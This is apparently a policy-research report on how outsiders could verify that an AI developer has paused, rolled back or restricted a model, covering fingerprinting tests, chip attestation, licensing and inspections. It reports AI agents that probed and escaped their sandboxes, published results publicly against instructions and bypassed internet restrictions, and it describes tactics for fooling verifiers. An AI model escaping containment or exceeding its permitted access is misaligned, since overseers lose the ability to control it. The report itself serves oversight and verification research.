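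A rival that fears the model will help build a stronger successor may care more about its use inside the company than about the public chatbot. Some models never have a public service to close. OpenAI trained several research models in May and June 2026 that it didn't intend to release, according to its account of a break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of those models was behind the break-in.

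### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted internal work several times in 2026. These halts show what outsiders learn when a developer stops something they had no access to.

OpenAI disclosed the first in July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods, and the model kept getting around its restrictions. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results to a public project on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

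OpenAI published this on 20 July, several weeks after the model had returned to use, so outsiders learned that it had stopped only after it had restarted. OpenAI cites no outside confirmation of either event. The GitHub submission was public, and other participants in the project had copied its method before OpenAI closed the submission. It was evidence that the model had run, but it gave outsiders no way to confirm that the model had later stopped.

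Traces like this sometimes turn up. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes thousands of messages that outside researchers found on a German site. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the incident. Such traces appear when containment fails, so if a verifier finds none, the system may still be running but be well contained.

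The second halt followed the Hugging Face attack in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this pause on 18 August, after the pause had ended. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and some other work had resumed under tighter controls.

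On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra, an upcoming model, to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Figures OpenAI later published show that over the following week, the share of graphics chips that went to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by 59.2 percent. Other models received 17.2 percent more, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. This implies that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only about 2 percent. Even with a perfect power meter, a rival would have had almost no chance of noticing that OpenAI had cut its work on Astra by more than half.

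Two outside researchers were at OpenAI for much of this time. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research each sent one between 21 July and 11 August. Their review doesn't confirm the pause, because they were assessing how OpenAI monitored its agents, using the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI has since named four embedded assessors, whose pilot work also concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

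The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and that staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Read literally, that wording still allowed staff to use the same models without tools.

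OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) noted that the company hadn't said how long it would last or which models it covered beyond the one in the incident. Without a list of models, even an inspector with full access couldn't have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its word. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

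OpenAI resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" of its frontier models on 1 October, after a pause it counted as 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have counted from the incident itself, and the wider pause may have been shorter.

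The public learned of the restart on 23 October, when OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Both it and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) report that training had by then been running for three weeks. OpenAI hadn't promised to announce the restart, but a competitor that had stopped its own models in response to the September announcement, and was waiting for news, would have been halted alone for 22 days. The published accounts of both the pause and the restart rely on OpenAI's own statements.

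### What developers have to disclose

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public can't reliably tell which AI systems a company uses internally, what those systems can do, what staff use them for or whether staff follow the stated safety rules. Outsiders can't examine internal use the way they can examine a public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, suggests that companies could run internal systems with fewer safety constraints than public ones, but it calls this speculative because outsiders know so little about those systems.

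Disclosure laws reveal little about whether a company is still running a system internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps* concludes that current regulation requires only minimal disclosure about internal development and use, because most obligations begin when a company releases a system. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send a state agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries wouldn't show whether a model was running on a given day, and a foreign government has no right to see them.

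Two rivals that wanted a halt to cover internal use would therefore have to write the duty to disclose into their own agreement. The agreement would need to name the models, specify whether staff may still use them and for what, and require each side to give notice before restarting a model.

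## Can outsiders tell that a model has been rolled back or throttled?

A customer of an AI service can't see which model wrote an answer. The operator attaches a model name to each reply and can use any name it likes. To check a rollback, a verifier therefore has to identify the model from its answers, which researchers call model fingerprinting.

Fingerprinting works because a language model calculates a probability for each candidate token and then draws one at random, and these probabilities differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47, Llama 3.3 answered 53 most often, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

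### Comparing answers from before and after

Before the halt, the verifier has to send a set of prompts to the newer model, many times each, and save the answers. It does the same with the older model if that is still available. After the halt, it sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service that supposedly runs the older model, and tests whether the new answers could have come from the same source as the saved ones.

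After an honest rollback, the system's answers should match the older model's and differ from the newer model's. A verifier that saved only the newer model's answers can show that something changed, but not that the older model is back. If it saved no answers from either model, it may be too late to collect them, because it can't query a model that the operator has withdrawn.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a formal statistical test, and later researchers often measure their own methods against it. They gave a model 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages and asked it to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. To compare two continuations of the same passage, they counted the positions at which both had the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, combines three averages of that count:

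D = (average among the "before" answers) + (average among the "after" answers) − 2 × (average between "before" and "after")

If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. If a different model wrote the later answers, answers will usually match others in their own set more closely than those in the other set. For example, averages of 12 matching tokens within each set and 9 between them give D = 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain this result, the verifier can shuffle the answers randomly between the two sets a thousand times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give 6 or more, the verifier concludes that the model has changed, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

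The test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4 percent with an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 in each set. The changes were mostly subtle, such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text. When Gao and colleagues swapped one model for another, the test detected every swap except some between members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75 percent. That exception matters for detecting a rollback because the newer and older models are usually closely related.

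Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, each one company's service for one Llama model. Eleven gave answers that didn't match the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test even though it had disclosed that it compressed models. The test may have missed the compression, or the company may not have compressed those models.

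*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of how sellers could secretly substitute models, gives more reason to doubt that the test can detect compression. On smaller models with compressed weights, its detection rate stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, which is no better than chance for a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software, so a verifier could mistake a routine software update for a rollback.

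*LLMmap* (2024) instead uses questions designed to bring out the differences between models, and a classifier trained to identify the model from its replies. According to Bruckner, it can identify 42 model versions with eight questions. But when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace modified models back to their originals, its first choice was right in only 5 of 22 cases. If a halt also covers a model's descendants, a verifier can't rely on a tool like this to recognise them.

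### Newer tests

Most of the progress since then has come from people worried about resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines whether "shadow APIs", indirect services that sell access to well-known models, deliver the models they advertise. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and secretly run a cheap one. Tests that catch this can also help a verifier, although the verifier is worried about a different kind of cheating.

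The most reliable of these tests may be the one in *KBF*, by Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026). It uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, to which the model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models are less likely to give. Questions about common facts are less useful because most models get them right, and so are questions about very obscure facts, because a model's guess changes each time. Fang and colleagues collected between 105 and 681 edge questions for each of 16 models and saved the models' answers. The test counts how often a service's answers differ from the saved ones, and compares that with how often the genuine model's answers differ from its own earlier answers.

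The test developed by Fang and colleagues caught all 155 of the model swaps they counted, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not including the cost of preparing the questions. On services with different instructions and settings, their test still made no mistakes, while the test developed by Gao and colleagues raised false alarms in 29 of 30 checks of unchanged models. Fang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so an independent repeat would be valuable. In a field audit of resellers, they flagged 7 of 28 endpoints.

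The 155 swaps leave out cases in which a model from a higher price tier replaces a cheaper one, because a dishonest reseller has no reason to make that swap. A halting party might make it, though, to keep running the newer model under the older one's name. Fang and colleagues report that their test catches most of these swaps too. A verifier with saved answers from the newer model can do better by comparing the service's answers with them. If they still match after the supposed rollback, the newer model is probably still running.

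Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, offer a cheaper test. They send a service five prompts, 50 times each, asking it to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it gives each answer. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another and report high detection rates. For the four models whose costs they calculated, the test was right more than 99.5 percent of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

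Miao and colleagues also estimated which model was answering by finding the one whose saved answers best explained the new ones. In simulations with 15 candidates, they were right 98 percent of the time after five answers to each prompt. Detecting a rollback should often be easier because the verifier may have only two candidates, although two versions of one model can be unusually alike.

Bruckner's study covers far more models but is less accurate. Using one-word answers from 165 models, he reached an error rate of 7.3 percent with his full set of prompts and 10.6 percent with about 120 requests, both measured at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. He collected the full set of about 326,000 answers for $34.44.

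Another group of tests looks for any change without trying to identify the model. Some services report the probability of each token along with the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) showed that testers can use these probabilities to detect a single step of extra training, with one token of output per request and at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many services don't report these probabilities.

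*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without seeing its token probabilities. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to zero, so that the model should always pick its most probable token. Then they looked for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. The unchanged model switches between the two, but even a tiny change to its weights tends to break the tie, and one of the answers disappears. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the test gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one about 90 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the next best method at the same cost. The experiments used small open models with up to 9 billion weights.

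Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model. A verifier could use the same method to date a rollback to within a day, or within an hour if it tested hourly, and to notice if the operator later changed the model back. It would need one of the other tests to identify the model.

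### How many questions does it take?

Suppose a verifier asks for a random number between 1 and 10. The newer model answers "7" half the time and the older one 40 percent of the time, and the verifier collected enough answers before the halt to know both figures precisely. It now wants to know which of the two is answering, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. If p and q are the two models' rates, the number of requests it needs is approximately

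n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² ÷ (p − q)²

where 1.645 is the value from the normal distribution that corresponds to a 5 percent error. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.4, n is about 266. The verifier sends 266 requests and concludes that the newer model is answering if it gets "7" at least 120 times. To cut both errors to 1 percent, it would need about 530 requests.

The number of requests needed depends heavily on how different the models are. If the older model said "7" only 20 percent of the time, 25 requests would be enough. If it said "7" 48 percent of the time, the verifier would need almost 6,800. A verifier that chooses good prompts needs far fewer requests. *SLICE* (2026) used two prompts on which each model's most common reply was one the other almost never gave, so a single reply was strong evidence of which model had answered.

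An operator can also make the difference harder to detect by mixing the models. If it sends 90 percent of requests to the older model and 10 percent to the newer one, the answer is "7" 41 percent of the time instead of 40. Distinguishing that from an honest rollback takes about 26,000 requests, roughly a hundred times as many as the original problem. Tests with many prompts do better than this single question, but mixing makes detection harder for them too. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, a cheaper substitute had to handle 15 to 34 percent of requests, depending on the pair of models, before two rounds of questions detected it 95 percent of the time. A substitute in the same class had to handle 22 to 55 percent.

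Miao and colleagues used their five prompts to estimate the share of requests each model handled. When two models each handled half the requests, the estimate was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt, and by less than 2 points with 500. This method could be useful if a halting party promises to limit the newer model to a certain share of public requests. It assumes that the operator assigns requests at random, and it does not measure the total number of requests.

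A verifier that runs a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate every day for a year will wrongly accuse an honest rival about 18 times. To avoid this, it should set a much stricter threshold, repeat any test that raises an alarm, or use a method designed for continuous checking. *SLICE* takes the last approach, with estimates whose error rate is meant to hold however often the auditor looks at the data.

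### Slower, weaker or more limited

A halting party may instead keep the same model in service but restrict it. A customer can measure some effect of each kind of restriction, but some of these measurements are weak evidence of how much computing the operator has given up.

| Change | What a customer can measure | What could mislead the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Whether the answers match those saved from each model | New instructions or serving software |
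| Compressed version | Small shifts in how often each answer appears | The shifts may be too small to detect |
| Less reasoning effort | Reported reasoning tokens, response times, scores on hard problems | The operator reports the token counts itself |
| Lower speed | Delay before the first token, tokens per second | Heavy demand, or more users sharing each chip |
| Stricter rate limits | Requests accepted before the service returns an error | Limits can differ between accounts |
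| Removed tools | Whether the model can still do a task that needs the tool | Customers may be able to connect their own tools |

A compressed model stores each weight with fewer bits, so it needs less memory and costs less to run. Because the results on compression conflict, a verifier should probably first test its method on an open model that it can compress itself. Even if the verifier clearly detected compression, that wouldn't show that the system had become much less capable. It also wouldn't show that the operator was using less computing power overall, because the operator could use the savings to serve more people.

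Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually hide most of it but charge for it, so they report how many tokens it took. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. If a developer promises to reduce reasoning effort, a verifier can send the same problems before and after the change and see whether the reported token count falls.

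The token count is still reported by the developer. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns that a provider could overstate it, or pad the reasoning with useless text, to charge customers more. *CoIn* (2025) presents a system that detected inflated counts with a success rate of up to 94.7 percent, but it has to work as a trusted third-party auditor. A halting party that wanted to cheat would instead report fewer tokens than the model used. It would lose some revenue, but a government might be willing to cover the loss. Scores on hard problems are a useful second check, because a model that still reasons at full length should keep solving them unless the operator deliberately spoils its answers.

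Outsiders can easily time a model's replies. Bruckner recorded how long each reply took and used the times to look for services that were replaying stored answers. A verifier could instead compare response times over several weeks, at the same hours and from the same places. But a slower service isn't necessarily doing less. Chips can process many users' requests together, which makes each user wait longer but increases the total output, so an operator could halve the speed every customer sees and still run the model more than before.

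Rate limits have the same weakness. A verifier can find the limit on its own account by sending requests until the service refuses one, but it can't see how many accounts there are or whether some have higher limits. If the verifier goes through a reseller, the refusal may not come from the developer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues sometimes hit limits on the marketplace OpenRouter because other customers were sending a lot of traffic.

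Tools are software that a model can operate, such as a web browser. To check whether an operator has removed web access, a verifier can prompt the model to open a page on the verifier's own server. If the server records a visit from the operator's machines, the tool still works. If it records no visit, the operator may have removed the tool, or the model may not have tried to use it. Removing the tool may also do little to limit the model, because customers can often connect it to their own tools.

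How a model uses tools can also help identify it. *AgentProv* (2026) gave 12 models tasks with tools available and compared which tools they chose. The test correctly matched all 12 models to themselves and told apart all 66 pairs of different models, even when the tools had random names. This might be useful for services that mainly sell agents, where a request for a random number would look out of place.

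### When the operator recognises the tester

New instructions or settings can make an unchanged model look like a different one. When Miao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol a persona or told it to prefer certain options, their test reported a mismatch every time. An operator could fake a rollback by leaving the newer model running with instructions that change its habits. This should fool a verifier that only checks whether answers differ from the newer model's. It would be much harder to make the newer model match the older one's saved answers on prompts the operator has never seen.

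The operator might also recognise the test. If it knows the prompts in advance, it can store the older model's answers and replay them in the right proportions. *AgentProv* describes such replay as undetectable on the prompts the operator has prepared for. Fang and colleagues likewise say their method offers no cryptographic security against an operator that recognises every question. The usual defence is to ask new questions that look like ordinary requests. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is designed around such questions, but the verifier needs its own copy of the genuine model, in this case the older one, which it usually can't get unless the weights are public.

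Bruckner argues more generally that cheating shouldn't save an operator money, because imitating a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions would practically require running that model. This is convincing for a reseller that wants to cut costs, but not for a halting party, which can afford to run the older model for suspected testers while it keeps the newer one for chosen customers. Better questions wouldn't expose this, because the testers really are talking to the older model.

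Accounts that the operator can't trace to the verifier help here too, and the verifier can also ask real customers to run the tests. Even then, the verifier will probably miss a small group of favoured users. If one account in a thousand still gets the newer model, a random sample of 100 accounts has about a 10 percent chance of including one of them.

A verifier could not detect internal use by the developer's staff through customer accounts, no matter how many it had. A successful test identifies only the model that answered the verifier's questions, and the newer model could still be running at full capacity in the same building. To check the building's other work, the verifier would need the operator's cooperation, for example to re-run a sample of it on trusted machines.

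## Can the chips themselves prove that they are not running a model?

Many recent AI chips can produce a signed report identifying the chip and the software it loaded at startup. Companies use this procedure, called attestation, to check rented hardware before trusting it with secrets. A rival could ask for the same reports during a halt, although engineers designed them for a narrower purpose.

### How a chip reports on itself

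Attestation begins at the factory, where the manufacturer fixes a secret key permanently in the chip. On Nvidia's H100 the key sits in fuses, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an assessment of twenty ways of using hardware to govern AI. The manufacturer vouches for a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the secret key, but only the chip can make one.

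When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. In a measured start-up, it also calculates a hash of each piece of software before loading it. A hash is a short number that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the software changes.

The verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number and its hashes. The random number shows that the report is not a recording of an earlier one. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved software. A hash that is not on the list means that the chip has loaded something the verifier has not approved.

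Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's code and data so that even the machine's owner can't read them. Ansari says this protection covers only one AI chip at a time, which would exclude any model too large for a single chip. Newer hardware seems to have removed that limit. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors that Nvidia announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection between them. If the claims hold up in production, a caveat VentureBeat raises, attestation could cover a group of chips serving one large model.

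Confidential computing hides a machine's work from its owner, and it would hide that work from an inspector too. An attestation report might show that a rack is genuine and has loaded approved firmware while the supposedly halted model is still running on it. To rule that out, the report would also have to cover the program that loads the model, and that program would have to record a hash of the weights. Ansari cites researchers who considered such detailed checks impossible without seeing the customer's code or data, though they thought the technology was getting closer.

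### From one chip to every chip

Even a perfect report shows only that one chip is running approved software at one moment, but the halting party claims that no chip is running a particular model. To confirm that claim, the verifier needs a complete list of the halting party's chips, reports from all of them, and a way to stop unapproved work from starting.

The list is easier to compile for new chips than for old ones. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a registry could record each chip as it leaves the production line. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, describes this as much easier than tracing chips already sold. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine how governments could, within about a year, start checking where a chip is, who is using it and what for. They wrote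 about American export controls but think the same checks could help monitor international agreements.

Attestation can support the location check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They could show that a declared chip hasn't moved to another continent, but they couldn't check a chip missing from the list.

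Missing reports are a problem even with a perfect list. Suppose a halting party has 100,000 chips and 99 percent of them send good reports. The other 1,000 may be broken or switched off, but they could also run 62 copies of the halted model, at the earlier illustrative figure of sixteen chips per copy. The verifier would have to assume that every chip with a missing report was working until someone proved otherwise.

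A chip can also send a good report at noon and restart with different software five minutes later. The verifier could ask for reports at random times, but a record of everything the chip had done since the last report would be more useful. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that the H100 has no sealed log and that whoever controls the server can reset or forge the chip's activity counters. Even reliable counters wouldn't be enough, because a total number of calculations doesn't identify the model. The LessWrong essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* makes a similar objection to checks on total training computation, or on how much of a chip's work is training.

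The mechanism that stops unapproved work would need a list of permitted models rather than forbidden ones, because any small change to the halted model would give it a new hash. It would then block every model not on the list, and Harack and colleagues doubted that this was practical.

The list must also specify each model's exact weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a way to exploit cryptographic proofs that a machine has run a model correctly. An operator can keep a model's design and size but choose weights that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and the proof remains valid. During a halt, an operator could use this to claim that its chips had spent all day running a large permitted model, when they had spent most of that time running the halted one.

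### Chips that stop without permission

Attestation shows a verifier what a chip has loaded but doesn't stop the chip from loading something else. Several proposed designs would add that control. The simplest is an expiring licence, which the researcher James Petrie proposed in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses it under the name offline licensing.

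In a typical design, the chip generates a random number and its operator sends that number to a licensing authority. The authority signs it and returns it as a licence. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. The chip stops when the allowance reaches zero. An operator can't reuse an old licence because the chip generates a new number each time.

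Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building this mechanism into the chip's circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of logic that the chip needs, and each would require its own licence. The authority's public key would be part of the wiring, so new software couldn't replace it. Ansari reports that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 percent. Disabling a few blocks wouldn't unlock the chip, but Ansari notes that the blocks would be spread across its surface and physically exposed, with no single protective shell.

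Licensing would suit a halt on all of a country's chips well. The authority would stop issuing licences, and every chip's licence would run out. If each licence covered half a day's work and operators couldn't stockpile them, this would take at most half a day of use. But some versions would leave a loophole. Ansari describes one in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping, so 100,000 unlicensed chips could still do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

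Ordinary licences are much less useful when the halt covers only one named model, because the chips still need licences for their permitted work and a licensed chip can run any model. The licence would have to depend on what the chip runs.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are meant to allow conditions on how an AI chip is used. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes hardware that combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a second chip that checks the AI chip's use and can enforce rules. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor. If someone broke into the enclosure, the hardware would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

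The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) lists rules the hardware might enforce. One would require a current licence for computations of a certain size. Another, like the scheme Scher and Thiergart considered, would encrypt a model's weights so that only particular flexHEG chips could use them. Those chips could then block decryption of the halted model, although any unencrypted copy made earlier would still run elsewhere.

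Whoever holds the signing key for a licence can switch off another country's AI industry, and Ansari expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party this power. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes that governments agree on the rules and use cryptography to ensure that the chips accept only those rules. For a reciprocal halt, each rival could hold one of two keys, and a chip would need signatures from both. Either side could then stop the other's chips by withholding its signature, but this would also stop its own, which might discourage a government from doing so without good reason. Ansari knows of no prototype of such shared control and rates it as speculative.

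### Chips that can run only approved models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired" pause on training new frontier models. Factories would switch from making chips that can train such models to making inference-only chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict operations needed for training and could also be set up to run only approved models.

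The proposal is mainly meant to stop training while inference continues, so it doesn't fully apply to halting a running system. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and co-author, argues that cheating would be hard because training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for probably four to six months. But running a halted model takes far fewer chips and much less time. The restriction to approved models is therefore the important part for verifying a halt.

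The strictest version builds a model's weights into the chip. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article from March 2026, describes the first such product, the HC1 from Taalas, a start-up in Toronto. The chip contains Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and can't run any other model. Taalas claims about 17,000 tokens a second per user at around 200 watts, but nobody had published an independent test. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips.

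A verifier that had inspected the design of such a chip could ignore it in most halts, because no software update would let it run the halted model. However, the HC1 has some rewritable memory for adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust how the model behaves), so an owner can still modify the built-in model to some extent. If the halt covers the built-in model, the only options are to keep the chip switched off or destroy it.

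None of this helps with the chips that companies already own. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by three of the proposal's authors, explains that states would phase out existing chips as production of the new ones increased. It concedes that a pause might not last unless the census of old chips is comprehensive enough.

| Design | What it could prevent during a halt | How far it has got |
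|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Any sustained work once a licence runs out | Near-term on existing security features, according to Ansari; a version that could resist a state needs more research |
| Built-in off-switches | The same, but harder to remove | A detailed circuit design that requires new chips |
| FlexHEG | Work that breaks the agreed rules | A research proposal; strong physical protection could take several years |
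| Inference-only chips for approved models | Use of any other model on those chips | A proposal from October 2026 |
| Chips with a built-in model | Use of any other model on those chips | One announced product, for a small model |

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full hardware controls, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. If they started at the end of 2026, the controls would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A halt before then would have to rely mostly on features that chips already have.

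### Testing a chip without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid trusting the chip. They assumed its owner might have altered the firmware and the server, and asked whether a verifier could still infer what the chip was doing from how quickly it solved problems. A chip secretly running a model should take longer, because the two jobs compete for the same circuits and memory.

They tested four kinds of problem on two Nvidia chips, the older T4 and the H100. In one, the T4 searched for a number whose hash fell below a target. They repeated the search 300 times with the chip otherwise idle, then with a small language model using about 2 gigabytes of its memory, and then with a larger one using about 9. The search took longer with the small model running and longer still with the larger one. But the search time also depends heavily on luck, so the verifier needs many attempts to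 draw a conclusion.

Two of the other tests measured different parts of the chip. In one, the chip repeatedly squared large numbers, each time starting from the previous result, and its times were much more regular than in the search. In the other, the H100 multiplied large matrices, the type of calculation that makes up most of a language model's work. Larger models running alongside caused longer delays. These tests use considerable power and memory, and running them continuously slows the chip's legitimate work.

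The fourth test is the most promising for a halt because it checks what is in the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, on average once a minute, it sends a new random number, and the chip must use the stored data to calculate an answer. If the owner has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it through a slower connection. In 550 measurements, the difference in response time exceeded 350 milliseconds, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion weights on the same chip, some of the random data no longer fitted in the chip's memory and the answer was visibly late.

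A smaller model might escape detection. The test leaves about 20 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory free. An operator could split a one-terabyte model across 50 chips, with 20 gigabytes on each, and might then pass the memory test on every chip. Normally 13 chips would be enough (ignoring the extra memory that a model needs while it works). The verifier could respond by filling almost all of the memory, which would be reasonable for chips that are supposed to be idle but impossible for chips that have permitted work to do.

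The owner could also use a different chip to pass the test. Monfared and colleagues add a check based on tiny rounding differences, but it identifies only the type of chip, so another H100 would pass. This loophole is limited because a hidden H100 that stores the verifier's data has little memory left for a model, so the swap frees one chip but occupies another. The test therefore shows only that the owner has set aside 60 gigabytes of H100 memory for each declared chip. Finding hidden chips remains a task for the inventory.

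Monfared and colleagues didn't set a threshold for calling a result suspicious, and they didn't measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss a violation. Those error rates would determine whether the tests could be used to verify a halt. With one test a minute on each of 100,000 chips, the verifier would run 144 million tests a day, and a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce 144 false alarms a day. The researchers present the tests as indicators that could supplement attestation, and they don't claim that the tests prove what a chip is doing. Even a reliable result wouldn't identify which model was running on the chip.

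### Old chips, Chinese chips and the people who hold the keys

Unlike attestation, timing tests work on chips without special security features, as the T4 results show. Data centers contain many such chips. A verifier could demand that the halting party switch off every chip that can't produce an attestation report, but this would make the agreement far more burdensome for a country with older hardware.

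China's chips are particularly hard to cover. *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, in the Hindustan Times, reports an Institute for Progress estimate that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's AI computing supply and remote access nearly a quarter. Owners of smuggled chips have a reason to keep them off any list. The chips that Chinese companies use remotely are in someone else's data center, so China would need the owner's help to keep a promise to report on them.

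Chinese companies also increasingly use Chinese chips. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes Huawei clusters of 15,488 chips. If these chips supported attestation, an American verifier would have to trust keys that a Chinese company had installed. China would have the same problem with Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia keeps its firmware secret and only Nvidia can sign it. A manufacturer that cooperated with its government could sign false reports or approve firmware with a hidden function without the other side's verifier detecting it.

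Physical access is the last major weakness. Researchers have published cheap, practical attacks on protected hardware of this kind, and Nvidia says its confidential computing is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. A cloud customer may accept that risk because the cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. During a halt, however, the machines' owner is under suspicion, and may be a state with excellent laboratories and years to develop an attack.

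Ansari therefore thinks that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because a determined state could eventually defeat any chip's protections. The verifier would still have to send people into the data center to check a sample of the chips for those signs.

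## What could inspectors confirm without trusting the rival's chips?

Inspectors who can enter a data center don't have to trust what its chips report. They can count the machines, watch someone unplug the power cables, and return later to check whether the cables are still unplugged. This may be enough if the halting party has promised to switch the whole site off. Verification gets much harder when some machines stay on for permitted work. In both cases, the halting party has to let the inspectors in.

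### Switching everything off

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would limit the training of new models. Companies could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Owners would have to power off any chips that nobody could check well enough, and inspectors or approved devices would continually verify that those chips stayed off.

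In a complete halt, that fallback would apply to every chip. The draft treaty and older arms-control practice suggest a procedure like this one:

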